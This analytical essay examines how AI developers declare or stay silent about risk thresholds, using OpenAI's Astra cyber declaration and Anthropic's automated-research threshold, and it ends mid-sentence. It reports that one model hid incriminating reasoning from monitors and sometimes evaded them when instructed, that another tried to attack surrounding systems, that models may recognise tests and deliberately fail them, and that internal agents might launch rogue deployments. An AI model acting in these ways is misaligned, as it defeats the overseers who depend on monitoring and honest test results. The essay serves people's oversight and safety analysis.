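On the night of August 6, after several days of tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and it published this conclusion the next day. It paused any work on Astra that did not meet its stricter controls, which included isolated test environments, restricted network access and better protection of the model's weights. It also promised to test the model with government agencies and selected safety organizations. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI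 had voluntarily told the administration it planned to delay the release. Axios said this might be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risks.

The framework did not clearly require all this. It requires additional safeguards for models that have reached the Critical level or that OpenAI forecasts will reach it, but it requires a halt in development only once a model has reached that level. OpenAI had to decide how much the framework required when a model might have reached it, and chose a partial pause.

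On August 18, OpenAI gave a fuller account of both the break-in and the threshold. A significant amount of Astra work was still on hold, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work to the new environments first. Its monitoring system now sent top-priority alerts to safety, security and research staff, who had 30 minutes to establish that an alert was false. If they couldn't, OpenAI expected them to pause the activity. Readers can separate most of the causes by comparing this account with the September 1 announcement.

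| Measure | Main cause |
|---|---|
| Pause on research work in which models could run code or reach the internet | Break-in |
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Break-in |
| Stronger isolation of research environments in general | Break-in |
| Monitoring of training and tests with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Break-in |
| Strictest security level for Astra and other cyber work, with a pause until the work complied | Threshold |
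| Monitoring of every other use of Astra with tools | Threshold |
| Restricted access to Astra's strongest cyber abilities | Threshold |
| Delay of the largest planned reinforcement learning run until August 28 | Unclear |
| Rewriting of the Preparedness Framework | Both |

The two-week pause is the measure most easily mistaken for a response to the threshold. It included some of Astra's training, but OpenAI later explained that it had paused the work after the break-in to harden its training systems. The delayed run, which was meant for future versions of Astra, is harder to classify. OpenAI held it back while setting higher standards for the safety and security of the training environment, which both events had made more urgent.

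OpenAI was already rebuilding its security, so the declaration added less to its costs than the full list of measures suggests. In the comparison above, the break-in had lowered D. It had probably raised L too, because a second hidden problem would have looked much worse so soon after the first. Astra therefore shows that OpenAI would raise an alarm under fairly favorable conditions, but it is weaker evidence about whether a developer with no recent incident would interrupt its work for a threshold alone.

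OpenAI announced its finding on September 1, four days after it restarted the large run. It also judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release, so the finding required no new halt. OpenAI had already accepted much of the burden while the answer was uncertain, which is the right order if the aim is to protect people during development. The timing could still raise the suspicion that OpenAI waited to announce the finding until it would be less disruptive, but the August warning had made silence difficult because people were waiting for the result.

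OpenAI released Astra broadly, but at first only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work. Defenders were to get access later through a program called Daybreak Blue. Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also used the hardest tasks from the test behind the Hugging Face break-in to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned work. Sol tried to in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to its system card that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

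The system card also disclosed a weakness in one of the main safeguards. Much of OpenAI's monitoring relies on the reasoning a model writes as it works, and Astra was better than Sol at keeping incriminating information out of that reasoning. In tests where OpenAI told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI still judged the whole set of safeguards sufficient, partly because Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol.

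Declaring a threshold crossed can also disrupt customers' work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) explained that the safeguards can mistake legitimate work for misuse and slow or stop it, even when the work has nothing to do with cybersecurity. A ChatGPT user may be able to review the flagged action and continue, but a task run through OpenAI's programming interface stops. OpenAI had not announced a release date before August 7, so nobody outside the company can say how long the threshold delayed Astra, which came out 27 days after that date.

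### Declaring before the evidence is in

Declaring a threshold crossed as a precaution lets a developer protect people before it is certain about the model's capabilities. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, praised OpenAI in *Risky Business* for rating ChatGPT Agent High without definitive evidence. NTI called the rating an example of the precaution that new technologies require.

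Declaring a crossing at a lower probability makes each alarm weaker evidence. Suppose a developer used to declare a threshold crossed when the chance was at least 50%, and now does so at 10%. It tests 100 models, of which 60 have a 5% chance each of having crossed, 25 have a 20% chance, and 15 have an 80% chance. On average, 3 models in the first group have crossed, 5 in the second, and 12 in the third.

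| | Declares at 50% | Declares at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | 15 | 40 |
| Crossings declared | 12 of 20 (60%) | 17 of 20 (85%) |
| False alarms | 3 | 23 |
| Chance of a crossing after a declaration | 80% | 42.5% |
| Chance of a crossing after silence | 9.4% | 5% |

The new rule catches five more crossings but raises 20 more false alarms. If a missed crossing is four times as bad as a false alarm, the two rules are equally good, with a loss of 35 each. A 10% cutoff suits someone who considers a missed crossing nine times as bad, and with that weighting the new rule reduces the loss from 75 to 50. A developer with a light duty will tend toward a low cutoff whatever observers prefer, because false alarms place little burden on it.

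Observers lose much less information if the developer says whether each declaration is a finding or a precaution. In the example, a finding would mean an 80% chance of a crossing, a precautionary declaration a 20% chance, and silence a 5% chance. Someone who hears only that the developer "declared" a crossing has to average the first two. OpenAI made the distinction for Astra. It was less clear about GPT-5.6, which it said it was "treating" as High in both cybersecurity and biology, since that wording could describe either a finding or a precaution.

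Precautionary declarations can also remain unresolved. Once the safeguards are in place, a developer has less reason to find out whether a model needs them, and the research is slow. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to learn how much its models help with biological work, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. OpenAI was still rating models High in biology as a precaution in September 2026, 14 months after ChatGPT Agent. Astra exceeded the warning score on three of the four tests for that level, but OpenAI thought two of those three might have become too easy to be useful and that further laboratory studies might change its conclusion.

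If one of these models did cross the threshold during those 14 months, no new alarm sounded. Observers know that OpenAI has safeguards for the High level, but not whether novices can now get the help that the threshold describes. A government that waits for a finding before acting could wait a long time. Anthropic, for its part, had only a weak case for asking governments and other companies to act, because it was uncertain itself.

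### Declarations as advertising

Potential customers also learn from a declaration that a model is powerful. Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that accepts inflated claims about a technology and so helps to spread them. People suspect hype more strongly when the warning comes from the company that sells the product.

If A is the commercial value of the publicity, the developer declares a real crossing when D − A is less than q × L. Publicity therefore reduces the incentive to stay silent. But if A is larger than D, the developer also gains from declaring crossings that have not happened, unless people are likely to expose the exaggeration. With a $100 million duty and publicity worth $150 million, it might declare a crossing for every model, and observers would learn nothing from its declarations. A $300 million duty would make false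 declarations unprofitable, which is another reason for heavy duties.

Parts of the Astra announcements could serve as advertising. On August 7, OpenAI reported "significant advancements in agentic coding and cybersecurity", and many customers want coding ability. Nobody outside the company could buy the model yet, and most outsiders could not test it. But OpenAI also restricted the abilities it had described and warned customers about interruptions. It disclosed that Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench might be inflated, which a company interested only in publicity would have had little reason to do.

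The suspicion that a declaration is marketing is weaker for biology, because few legitimate customers want a model that can help a novice make a weapon, and the publicity can be unwelcome. Fortune introduced ChatGPT Agent as a product that could gather data, build spreadsheets and, "just maybe, build a biological weapon". Observers can therefore give more weight to a declaration when few customers would pay for the ability it describes, or when it comes with real limits on selling that ability.

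## One threshold from definition to declaration: automated AI research at Anthropic

Anthropic made its declaration in November 2026, just over two years after it first set a threshold for automated AI research. In the meantime it had split the threshold in two, replaced it, and revised the replacement twice. Its concern stayed much the same. AI that speeds up AI research could improve faster than people can test it or guard against it, and other dangerous abilities would then arrive sooner.

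| Date | What would count as a crossing |
|---|---|
| October 15, 2024 | AI can significantly advance AI development |
| March 31, 2025 | Lower level: AI can fully automate entry-level AI research. Higher level: AI dramatically speeds up "effective scaling" |
| February 24, 2026 | AI compresses two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| April 2, 2026 | The pace of progress in AI capabilities doubles; doubling researchers' productivity is not enough |
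| July 8, 2026 | The pace actually doubles, and not only by comparison with an estimate of progress without AI |

### From entry-level research to a doubled pace

Anthropic called the lower of its two 2025 levels AI R&D-4. Once a model crossed it, Anthropic would have to write an affirmative case identifying the most pressing risks from models that pursue the wrong goals and explaining how the company had reduced those risks. The higher level concerned effective scaling, which combines growth in computing power with growth in how efficiently models use it.

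On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4. It added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". When it launched the previous model, Opus 4.5, it had promised a report on sabotage risks for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, and it published one for Opus 4.6. Anthropic was already doing much of the work that a crossing would have required, so it had little to gain from falsely denying one.

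Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote its policy and replaced the entry-level threshold with a much higher one, a doubled pace of progress. A company could hand all its entry-level research to AI and still be far from doubling its pace, because training runs and large experiments would take as long as before. Anthropic could now stay silent about models that might have met the old threshold. In its current policy, Anthropic writes that it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with lighter duties, a description that also fits the entry-level threshold it removed.

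The evidence behind the February verdict was also thin. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report that covers automated research. Anthropic had concluded, based partly on a survey of its own staff, that Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR thought the survey provided little evidence, because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and earlier METR research had found that people judge such things poorly. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it.

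METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but partly because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the original report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic relied substantially on unpublished evidence, such as internal test suites and monitoring for signs of acceleration. Outsiders therefore had no good way to check whether the verdict was right.

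The April revision settled an ambiguity that readers had pointed out. "Two years of progress in one" could mean that AI capabilities improved twice as fast or that researchers became twice as productive, and Anthropic chose the first meaning. It called the revision minor but noted in the changelog "some substantive changes" to better reflect its intent.

The July revision addressed a case in which AI tools double the pace of progress but other factors halve it, leaving the overall pace constant. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold. It wanted to capture the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, and the pace in this case might remain constant. Anthropic admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The same revision allowed a Risk Report to describe Anthropic's models as of a date up to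 30 days before publication. For the August report, that date was July 15, a week after the revision took effect.

### How the current definition works

Anthropic will consider the threshold met in either of two cases. One is a model that could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times their cost. The other is what Anthropic calls "dramatic acceleration", which has four conditions:

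- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities overall to improve at double the baseline rate.
- The new rate is double what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also double the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- The automation of research or engineering could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or general productivity.
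- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

Anthropic explains a doubled rate as two years' worth of progress in one year. In its example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined 9-fold gain. A second normal year would multiply that by nine again, so a year of doubled progress brings a gain of about 81-fold. An 18-fold gain in a year would be only about a third faster than normal, even though 18 is twice nine.

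Doubling researchers' productivity would achieve far less, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Researchers improve the algorithms, while computing power grows separately. If computing power still grows 3-fold, an 81-fold gain overall requires a 27-fold gain from algorithms, or three normal years of algorithmic progress. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If experiments and labor matter equally, the pace of algorithmic progress grows only with the square root of labor, so tripling that pace takes nine times as much labor.

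| | Computing power | Algorithms | Total gain in a year | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal year | 3-fold | 3-fold | 9-fold | 1 |
| Researchers twice as productive | 3-fold | 4.7-fold | 14-fold | 1.2 |
| Researchers nine times as productive | 3-fold | 27-fold | 81-fold | 2 |

Cotra estimates that labor must at first speed up four to nine times to double progress, and perhaps ten times after several months, because the easiest improvements run out sooner.

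Anthropic's choice in April therefore mattered. Its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculated that, if the new code was comparable to the old, coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, although others at METR disagree. If Kwa is right, counting doubled productivity would have required Anthropic to declare a crossing by the summer.

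### The August verdict in public and in private

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the public version of Anthropic's August Risk Report, in which the company wrote that leading indicators (early signs of a change) pointed to acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speed-up in 2025, but thought its models had since become a key reason the faster pace continued. *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (Benzinga, 2026) reports that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged.

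Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report that was less definite than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate of the acceleration was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

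METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July 15 models were low, but considered it plausible that those models "had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". Both can be true because the threshold warns of a trend that could become dangerous later. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and at Anthropic leaned toward thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then.

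Anthropic's public wording, "less than a factor of 2", was accurate for an estimate of 1.97, but it concealed how close the call was because it would also have been accurate for 1.2. If the estimate were as likely to be too low as too high, the chance that the true figure was above 2 would be almost 50%. Anthropic's belief that the estimate was probably too high reduces that chance, and a crossing also has to meet other conditions. Even if all this brought the probability of a crossing down to 30%, an observer who wanted to act at 20% would have needed to know that.

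OpenAI declared a possible crossing that same month because it could not rule one out. By that standard, Anthropic would have had to make a declaration too. Anthropic's October 2024 policy would also have required one, because it made the company argue that a model was far enough from each threshold, and 1.97 is close to 2. Under the current policy, the threshold is met only if Anthropic determines that it is. This shift in the burden of proof may have done more than any change in the definition to prevent a declaration in August.

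### What METR measured and why Cotra saw a crossing

METR published a broader study on November 5, after almost three months of unusually close access to Anthropic's data and staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did so because the information could speed up other developers.

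Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that most of the METR team concluded Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On an index that combines many benchmarks, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models or because it tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

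Outsiders could not have found this acceleration on their own. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the released models alone are compatible with a single jump and an otherwise unchanged pace. The case for a lasting acceleration depends on models that Anthropic used internally but had not released. Anthropic's published estimates had also been lower. The system card for Opus 5.5 in September gave a speed-up of at least 1.5, and a card for one of its Haiku models gave about 1.7.

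On November 6, Cotra compared METR's public findings with Anthropic's policy and concluded that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already. Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal opinion and had not seen the redacted evidence. The estimate that labor must speed up about tenfold also fits informal polls in which Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. But staff voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

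On a strict reading of the policy, METR's central figures fall somewhat short of a doubling. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace had risen from 1 to 2, AI would have added 0.8, so the pace without AI would have been 1.2. The actual pace would be only about 1.7 times that, and would have to reach 2.4 to be double. METR's baseline may also be too low for the other comparison, which uses Anthropic's fastest earlier period. Brinsa notes that a relatively slow stretch before late 2025 could make the later increase look larger than it is.

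But a pace of 3, which METR also considered possible, would pass the comparison with progress without AI. The share due to AI is also uncertain. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but one Anthropic researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Since the definition also covers a doubling that Anthropic expects, Cotra could be right even if the pace in October had not quite doubled. The measurements made a crossing plausible, but whether to declare one depended heavily on the forecast.

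### Three versions of a prospectus

Anthropic announced its verdict in a document written for investors, its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A company must submit this form to US regulators before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic filed it on October 26, then amended it twice in 15 days. Zinner quotes all three versions.

| Date | What Anthropic wrote |
|---|---|
| October 26 | It "may not identify a significant acceleration" until after one has occurred |
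| November 2 | It had "in the past not identified" such an acceleration until afterward, and it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 10 | It had "made a determination that we have met this threshold" |

Anthropic based the determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on observations of current models. It also deleted a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had written that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, because the card covers one model and the determination concerns where Anthropic's research is heading.

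The admission in the November 2 version bears on how much anyone could have inferred from Anthropic's silence. Anthropic had missed an acceleration before, and it explained that much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators". A benchmark trend shows a faster pace only after the research behind the new models has finished. If Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15, its declaration came at least 118 days late. At double the usual pace, it would have made almost eight months of ordinary progress in that time. An alarm based on expectations can avoid this delay.

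Such an alarm is also harder to check. Anthropic did not specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR had seen forecasts for future models, but Anthropic's redactions kept it from sharing them. Sam McCandlish helps make these determinations as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. According to Brinsa, he acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

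Observers could also easily have missed the declaration. On November 12, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on the policy page where the company reports on its thresholds. The latest entry on that page was the August Risk Report.

### Honest difficulty or a moving line

The timing of these changes looks bad for Anthropic. It dropped the entry-level threshold two weeks after admitting that the threshold was getting harder to rule out. It excluded doubled productivity at the start of the quarter in which, by Kwa's figures, its researchers had more than doubled theirs. One week before the date its next verdict would cover, it excluded a speed-up that merely offsets a slowdown.

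All three changes made the threshold harder to cross, which is some evidence that Anthropic was trying to avoid an alarm. If honest corrections were equally likely to raise or lower the threshold, three independent ones would all raise it only one time in eight, while a developer trying to avoid an alarm would raise it almost every time. The evidence against Anthropic is weaker than these odds suggest, because the changes were not independent. The April and July changes both follow from its attempt to separate self-reinforcing acceleration from the ordinary benefits of useful tools.

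The July change also seems to have made no difference to the August verdict. By Benzinga's account, Anthropic did not believe that its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. Anthropic would therefore not have declared a crossing even if that comparison had still been enough by itself, so it would not have needed the revision to avoid an alarm.

The November determination is the best evidence of good faith. Anthropic relied on the word "expect" in its policy to declare a crossing early, when it could have pointed to METR's wide range of estimates, or to its own finding that Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold, and waited for more data. But silence had become risky by then, because METR's findings were public and investors can sue a company over a misleading prospectus. Anthropic had warned of an imminent crossing three days before METR published, but METR had already finished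 its work at the company, so Anthropic presumably knew the main conclusions. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether it would have made the same determination without METR or the share sale.

The April and July revisions look more like an honest struggle with a difficult definition than an attempt to avoid an alarm. Removing the entry-level threshold is harder to defend. Anthropic could barely justify not sounding that alarm, and the one that replaced it did not sound for more than eight months. During that time, governments and customers could not tell from Anthropic's silence about a doubled pace whether AI could already do an entry-level researcher's job. Anthropic could have kept reporting whether AI had reached the old threshold alongside the new one, even if reaching the old one no longer required it to do anything.

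### What followed the declaration

Anthropic plans mostly security and oversight work for this threshold. It will complete ambitious research projects on defending itself against the best-resourced attackers. It will keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats, suspicious behavior by staff or AI systems, and training that departs from its published principles for Claude. It will test Claude's behavior systematically, partly by examining the model's internal workings. It wants its own testers to become better at finding jailbreaks than all participants in its bug bounty programs combined. Its Risk Reports will cover progress on all of this, and at least one outside party will review them.

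The logging responds to a danger that Anthropic described to investors. Zinner quotes the company as warning that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as Claude takes over more of the work, and that people may find those processes hard to understand and control. Anthropic goes further in its recommendations for the whole industry, calling for a strong argument that not even a state-backed team or a developer's own chief executive could use the models to cause a catastrophe.

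Declaring that it had crossed the threshold added little to what Anthropic had to do. It had launched the security research projects by April 2, seven months before the determination, and its plans for the threshold do not require a pause. On November 10, it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

The policy does not make clear whether the November determination brings some of Anthropic's strongest promises into effect. These promises apply to "highly capable" models, meaning models that Anthropic concludes have crossed this threshold. They include promises to delay development when it has a clear lead or when its competitors can show that their own models are safe. The determination rests on a forecast and does not name a model, so Anthropic could have met the threshold without having a highly capable model. The promise that applies when it has a clear lead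 also covers a model it "will imminently develop", so whether that promise applies may depend on how soon Anthropic expects to have such a model.

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Anthropic's plans for the threshold also deal mainly with security and alignment, and the expected acceleration that led to the determination is a good reason to want more time for both. But Amodei had already called on the industry to slow down in September, well before the determination, so the delay might have happened without it. The delay is a bigger sacrifice than anything in the plans, so it is better evidence that Anthropic takes the danger seriously.

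The policy allowed the delay but did not clearly require it. In April, Anthropic had added a reminder that it could still pause whenever it thought that appropriate, and it writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing even where no promise applies. Unless one of the promises about highly capable models applies, Anthropic can end the delay whenever it likes and would not have to delay again after another crossing.

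## What can be inferred when no threshold is declared crossed

Before its November 2026 declaration, Anthropic published verdicts that it had not crossed its threshold for automated research, and observers had to decide how much reassurance to take from them. They face the same question about every threshold that no developer has declared crossed, whether the developer denies a crossing or says nothing. The answer depends on how likely a crossing was in the first place and how likely the developer was to declare it if it happened.

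### The arithmetic of silence

Let p be the prior probability of a crossing and d the declaration rate. If the developer raises no false alarms, the probability that a model has crossed the threshold, given silence, is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

The numerator is the chance of a crossing that the developer doesn't declare, and the denominator is the total chance of silence.

| Prior probability of a crossing | After silence, if the developer declares 90% of crossings | If it declares 60% | If it declares 30% |
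|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | 9% | 15% |
| 40% | 6% | 21% | 32% |
| 60% | 13% | 38% | 51% |
| 80% | 29% | 62% | 74% |

Suppose there is a 40% chance that a model has crossed a threshold. If the developer then declares no crossing, that chance falls to about 6% for a developer that declares 90% of crossings, and to about 32% for one that declares 30%. If the first developer also mistakenly declared crossings for 5% of the models that had not crossed the threshold, the chance after no declaration would rise only from 6.3% to 6.6%.

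As models improve, the absence of a declaration becomes less reassuring because a crossing is more likely to begin with. Even if a developer continues to declare 90% of crossings, the probability that an undeclared threshold has been crossed rises from 2% when the prior probability is 20% to 29% when it is 80%.

Observers also have to guess the declaration rate. An observer might think it equally likely that a developer declares 90% of crossings and that it declares none. After one silence, this observer's estimate of the probability of a crossing falls from 40% to about 27%. If the developer then reassesses the same model several times and stays silent each time, the estimate barely changes. The table compares this with silences from separate testers, each with an independent 45% chance of declaring a crossing.

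| Number of silences | Chance of a crossing, separate testers | Chance of a crossing, one developer | Chance that the developer is one that declares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| 1 | 27% | 27% | 39% |
| 2 | 17% | 25.2% | 38% |
| 3 | 10% | 25.02% | 37.5% |
| 5 | 3% | Just above 25% | 37.5% |

Silences from one developer share a cause, so they do not add up like independent tests. After two or three, the observer is almost sure that a developer willing to declare a crossing would have done so. The remaining doubt is whether this developer would ever declare one. Further silence can't resolve that doubt, because a developer that never declares is silent whatever its model can do, so the estimated probability of a crossing never falls below 25%. Even this is generous to the developer, since it assumes that each reassessment has an independent 90% chance of catching a crossing,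 whereas a developer that repeats the same flawed test will miss the same crossing again.

In general, if u is the probability that the developer never declares, repeated silence cannot lower the chance of a crossing below pu / (1 − p + pu). An observer who tolerates a 20% chance of danger can be reassured only if u is at most 37.5%, which is equivalent to the earlier requirement of 62.5% credibility.

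Each silence also lowers the observer's trust, because a developer that never declares crossings is more likely to stay silent than one that does. Trust falls further when each silence concerns a new model with its own 40% chance of having crossed the threshold. After three silences, the observer puts the chance that the developer declares crossings at only 21%. The observer also puts the chance that the third model has crossed at 33%, up from 27% for the first model after the first silence.

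A single declaration would rule out the possibility that the developer never declares a crossing, and silence about the next model would then leave a 6% chance that it had crossed the threshold. OpenAI's declaration about Astra made its later silences more informative than any number of denials could have. The declaration is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do about a crossing that was harder to detect or more damaging to admit.

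### Five explanations for silence

A developer may be silent because its model hasn't crossed the threshold, but silence has at least four other common explanations. Each leaves different public evidence.

| Explanation | Public evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| The model has not crossed the threshold | Skilled outsiders with full access try hard to draw out the ability, fail, and can name what the model lacks |
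| The tests were weak or late | Short trials, scores near the maximum, signs that the model recognized the tests, or higher scores from outsiders after release |
| The developer has not reached a verdict | A statement that it cannot rule out a crossing, or published results without a conclusion |
| The definition has changed | A comparison of the framework's versions, or results reported under the old definition |
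| The model is unreleased and outside the reporting rules | Findings by outsiders with access to internal models, disclosures by staff, or careful wording such as "first externally released" |

Weak testing has become harder to notice. Bengio and colleagues found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Outside measurements can expose a weak test, but they may come late or not at all. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which estimates the length of tasks AI agents can complete, that its limited capacity may delay measurements of a new model or force it to skip one. Developers sometimes revise their own tests after release. On September 22, 19 days after Astra came out, OpenAI (2026) recorded in the online change log for the model's system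 card that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations.

Observers usually can't tell that a developer is still deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold unless the developer says so. OpenAI said in August that Astra might be Critical and resolved the question 25 days later. If it had waited for a firm finding before saying anything, those 25 days would have looked like any other period without an alarm.

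When no threshold is declared crossed, observers can infer nothing about dangers that no threshold has ever covered. Comparing versions of a framework can reveal a changed definition, but it can't reveal these dangers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that most developers score near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks.

Unreleased models are the hardest case, because outsiders may not know they exist. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a rare exception. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR obtained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to nonpublic information about how the companies used them. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without people knowing. Someone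 who read only the documents published with model releases could have missed that evidence.

Small weaknesses at each stage add up. If a developer's tests catch 80% of crossings, it reaches a timely verdict on 90% of those, its definition still covers 90% of those, and its reporting rules apply to 80% of the models that remain, then it will declare only 52% of crossings. The absence of a declaration then lowers a 40% prior probability of a crossing to just 24%, even without accounting for the developer's reluctance to take on the duty.

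### Bare silence and reasoned denials

A developer can say nothing about a threshold, or it can state that a model is below it and explain why. Neither is an alarm, but outsiders can check the explanation.

According to gentic.news, which cites an analysis on the forum LessWrong, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026 without a system card. The analysis considered the model probably the best in the world at many tasks relevant to catastrophic risk. If this is correct, outsiders had no published tests of that version to examine and could infer almost nothing from the lack of a declaration.

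OpenAI concluded that Sol and Terra, two versions of GPT-5.6, were not Critical in cybersecurity. It wrote that they could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits but could not carry out autonomous attacks on hardened targets from start to finish. Because OpenAI named the missing ability, anyone who got one of these models to complete such an attack would have refuted the denial. When Astra later produced working attacks on a browser and an operating system, OpenAI could not easily have denied a crossing without giving up its earlier reasoning.

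When a developer reports that a model is below a threshold, the report covers only that model at that time. OpenAI reported that the July versions of GPT-5.6 did not reach the High threshold for AI self-improvement, and it reported the same for the August versions and, in September, for Astra. On November 17, 75 days after Astra's release, it determined that Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, did reach High. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, credits OpenAI for admitting this. An observer who had treated the three earlier reports as independent evidence that High was far off would have been badly surprised.

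OpenAI called GPT-6.2 Astra the first model it was "deploying externally" that met this threshold. That leaves open whether an unreleased model had met it earlier. If one had, the September denial could still have been accurate, because it concerned only the model OpenAI was releasing.

Reasoned denials lose much of their value when tests become saturated, meaning that most models now score near the top. Suppose 95% of models above a threshold pass a test, along with 20% of those below it. If the prior probability of a crossing is 40%, a failure lowers it to 4%, which is good grounds for a denial. If models below the threshold then improve until 90% of them also pass, a pass only raises the probability from 40% to 41%, so it provides almost no evidence. A developer can still deny a crossing, but it must rely on other evidence or its own judgment, and outsiders may be unable to check either.

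Saturation also hides later progress. If a model already has a nearly perfect score, its successor could cross the threshold without any visible change in the results. OpenAI faced this problem in September, when it thought two of Astra's biology tests might have become too easy. Harder tests are the obvious remedy, but a new test has no results from earlier models to help show which score should cause concern.

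Failures are less reassuring when a model recognizes that it is being tested. If 30% of the models above the threshold recognized the original test and deliberately failed it, a model that failed would have a 22% chance of being above the threshold, instead of 4%. A model can recognize a test without underperforming on it, and observers rarely have direct evidence of underperformance. But OpenAI found more signs of test recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, so the possibility of deliberate failure deserves more weight than it did a few months earlier.

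### When silence is bad news

If a developer has not declared a threshold crossed, that does not show that its model is safe. The silence may be good news, like a smoke detector's, or it may be more like a car seller's refusal to show an inspection report.

In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom explained why silence can be bad news. Their argument applies when a sender can prove what it knows at no cost and the receiver knows that the sender has the information. In the earlier example, capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the developer wants observers to think it is low. If nobody published anything, observers would expect 0.5, so every developer with a model below 0.5 would gain by publishing its results. The models without published results would then lie between 0.5 and 1, with an average of 0.75. Developers with models below 0.75 would now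 want to publish too, which would raise the average again. This continues until only a developer with the most capable possible model has nothing to gain from publishing, so observers should assume that any developer who stays silent has such a model.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers still withhold some information, such as earnings forecasts whose release would change a firm's share price but not its future earnings. His explanation was that investors may not know whether a manager has any such information, so they can't tell whether a silent manager is hiding bad news or has nothing to report.

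In the capability example, suppose observers think there is a 75% chance that the developer has conclusive test results. A developer without results has to stay silent. A developer with results publishes them if capability is below two-thirds and hides them if it is above. Observers who see no results expect a capability of exactly two-thirds, so a developer at that level is indifferent between publishing and hiding. The cutoff falls to 0.59 if the chance of having results is 50% and rises to 0.83 if it is 96%. Silence still raises observers' estimate of capability, but they can't tell developers hiding dangerous results from those without results. Dai and colleagues build on this research in their work on private testing.

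One formula combines the alarm with the inspection report. Let e be the probability that a developer with a safe model publishes convincing evidence of its safety. After bare silence, the probability of a crossing is

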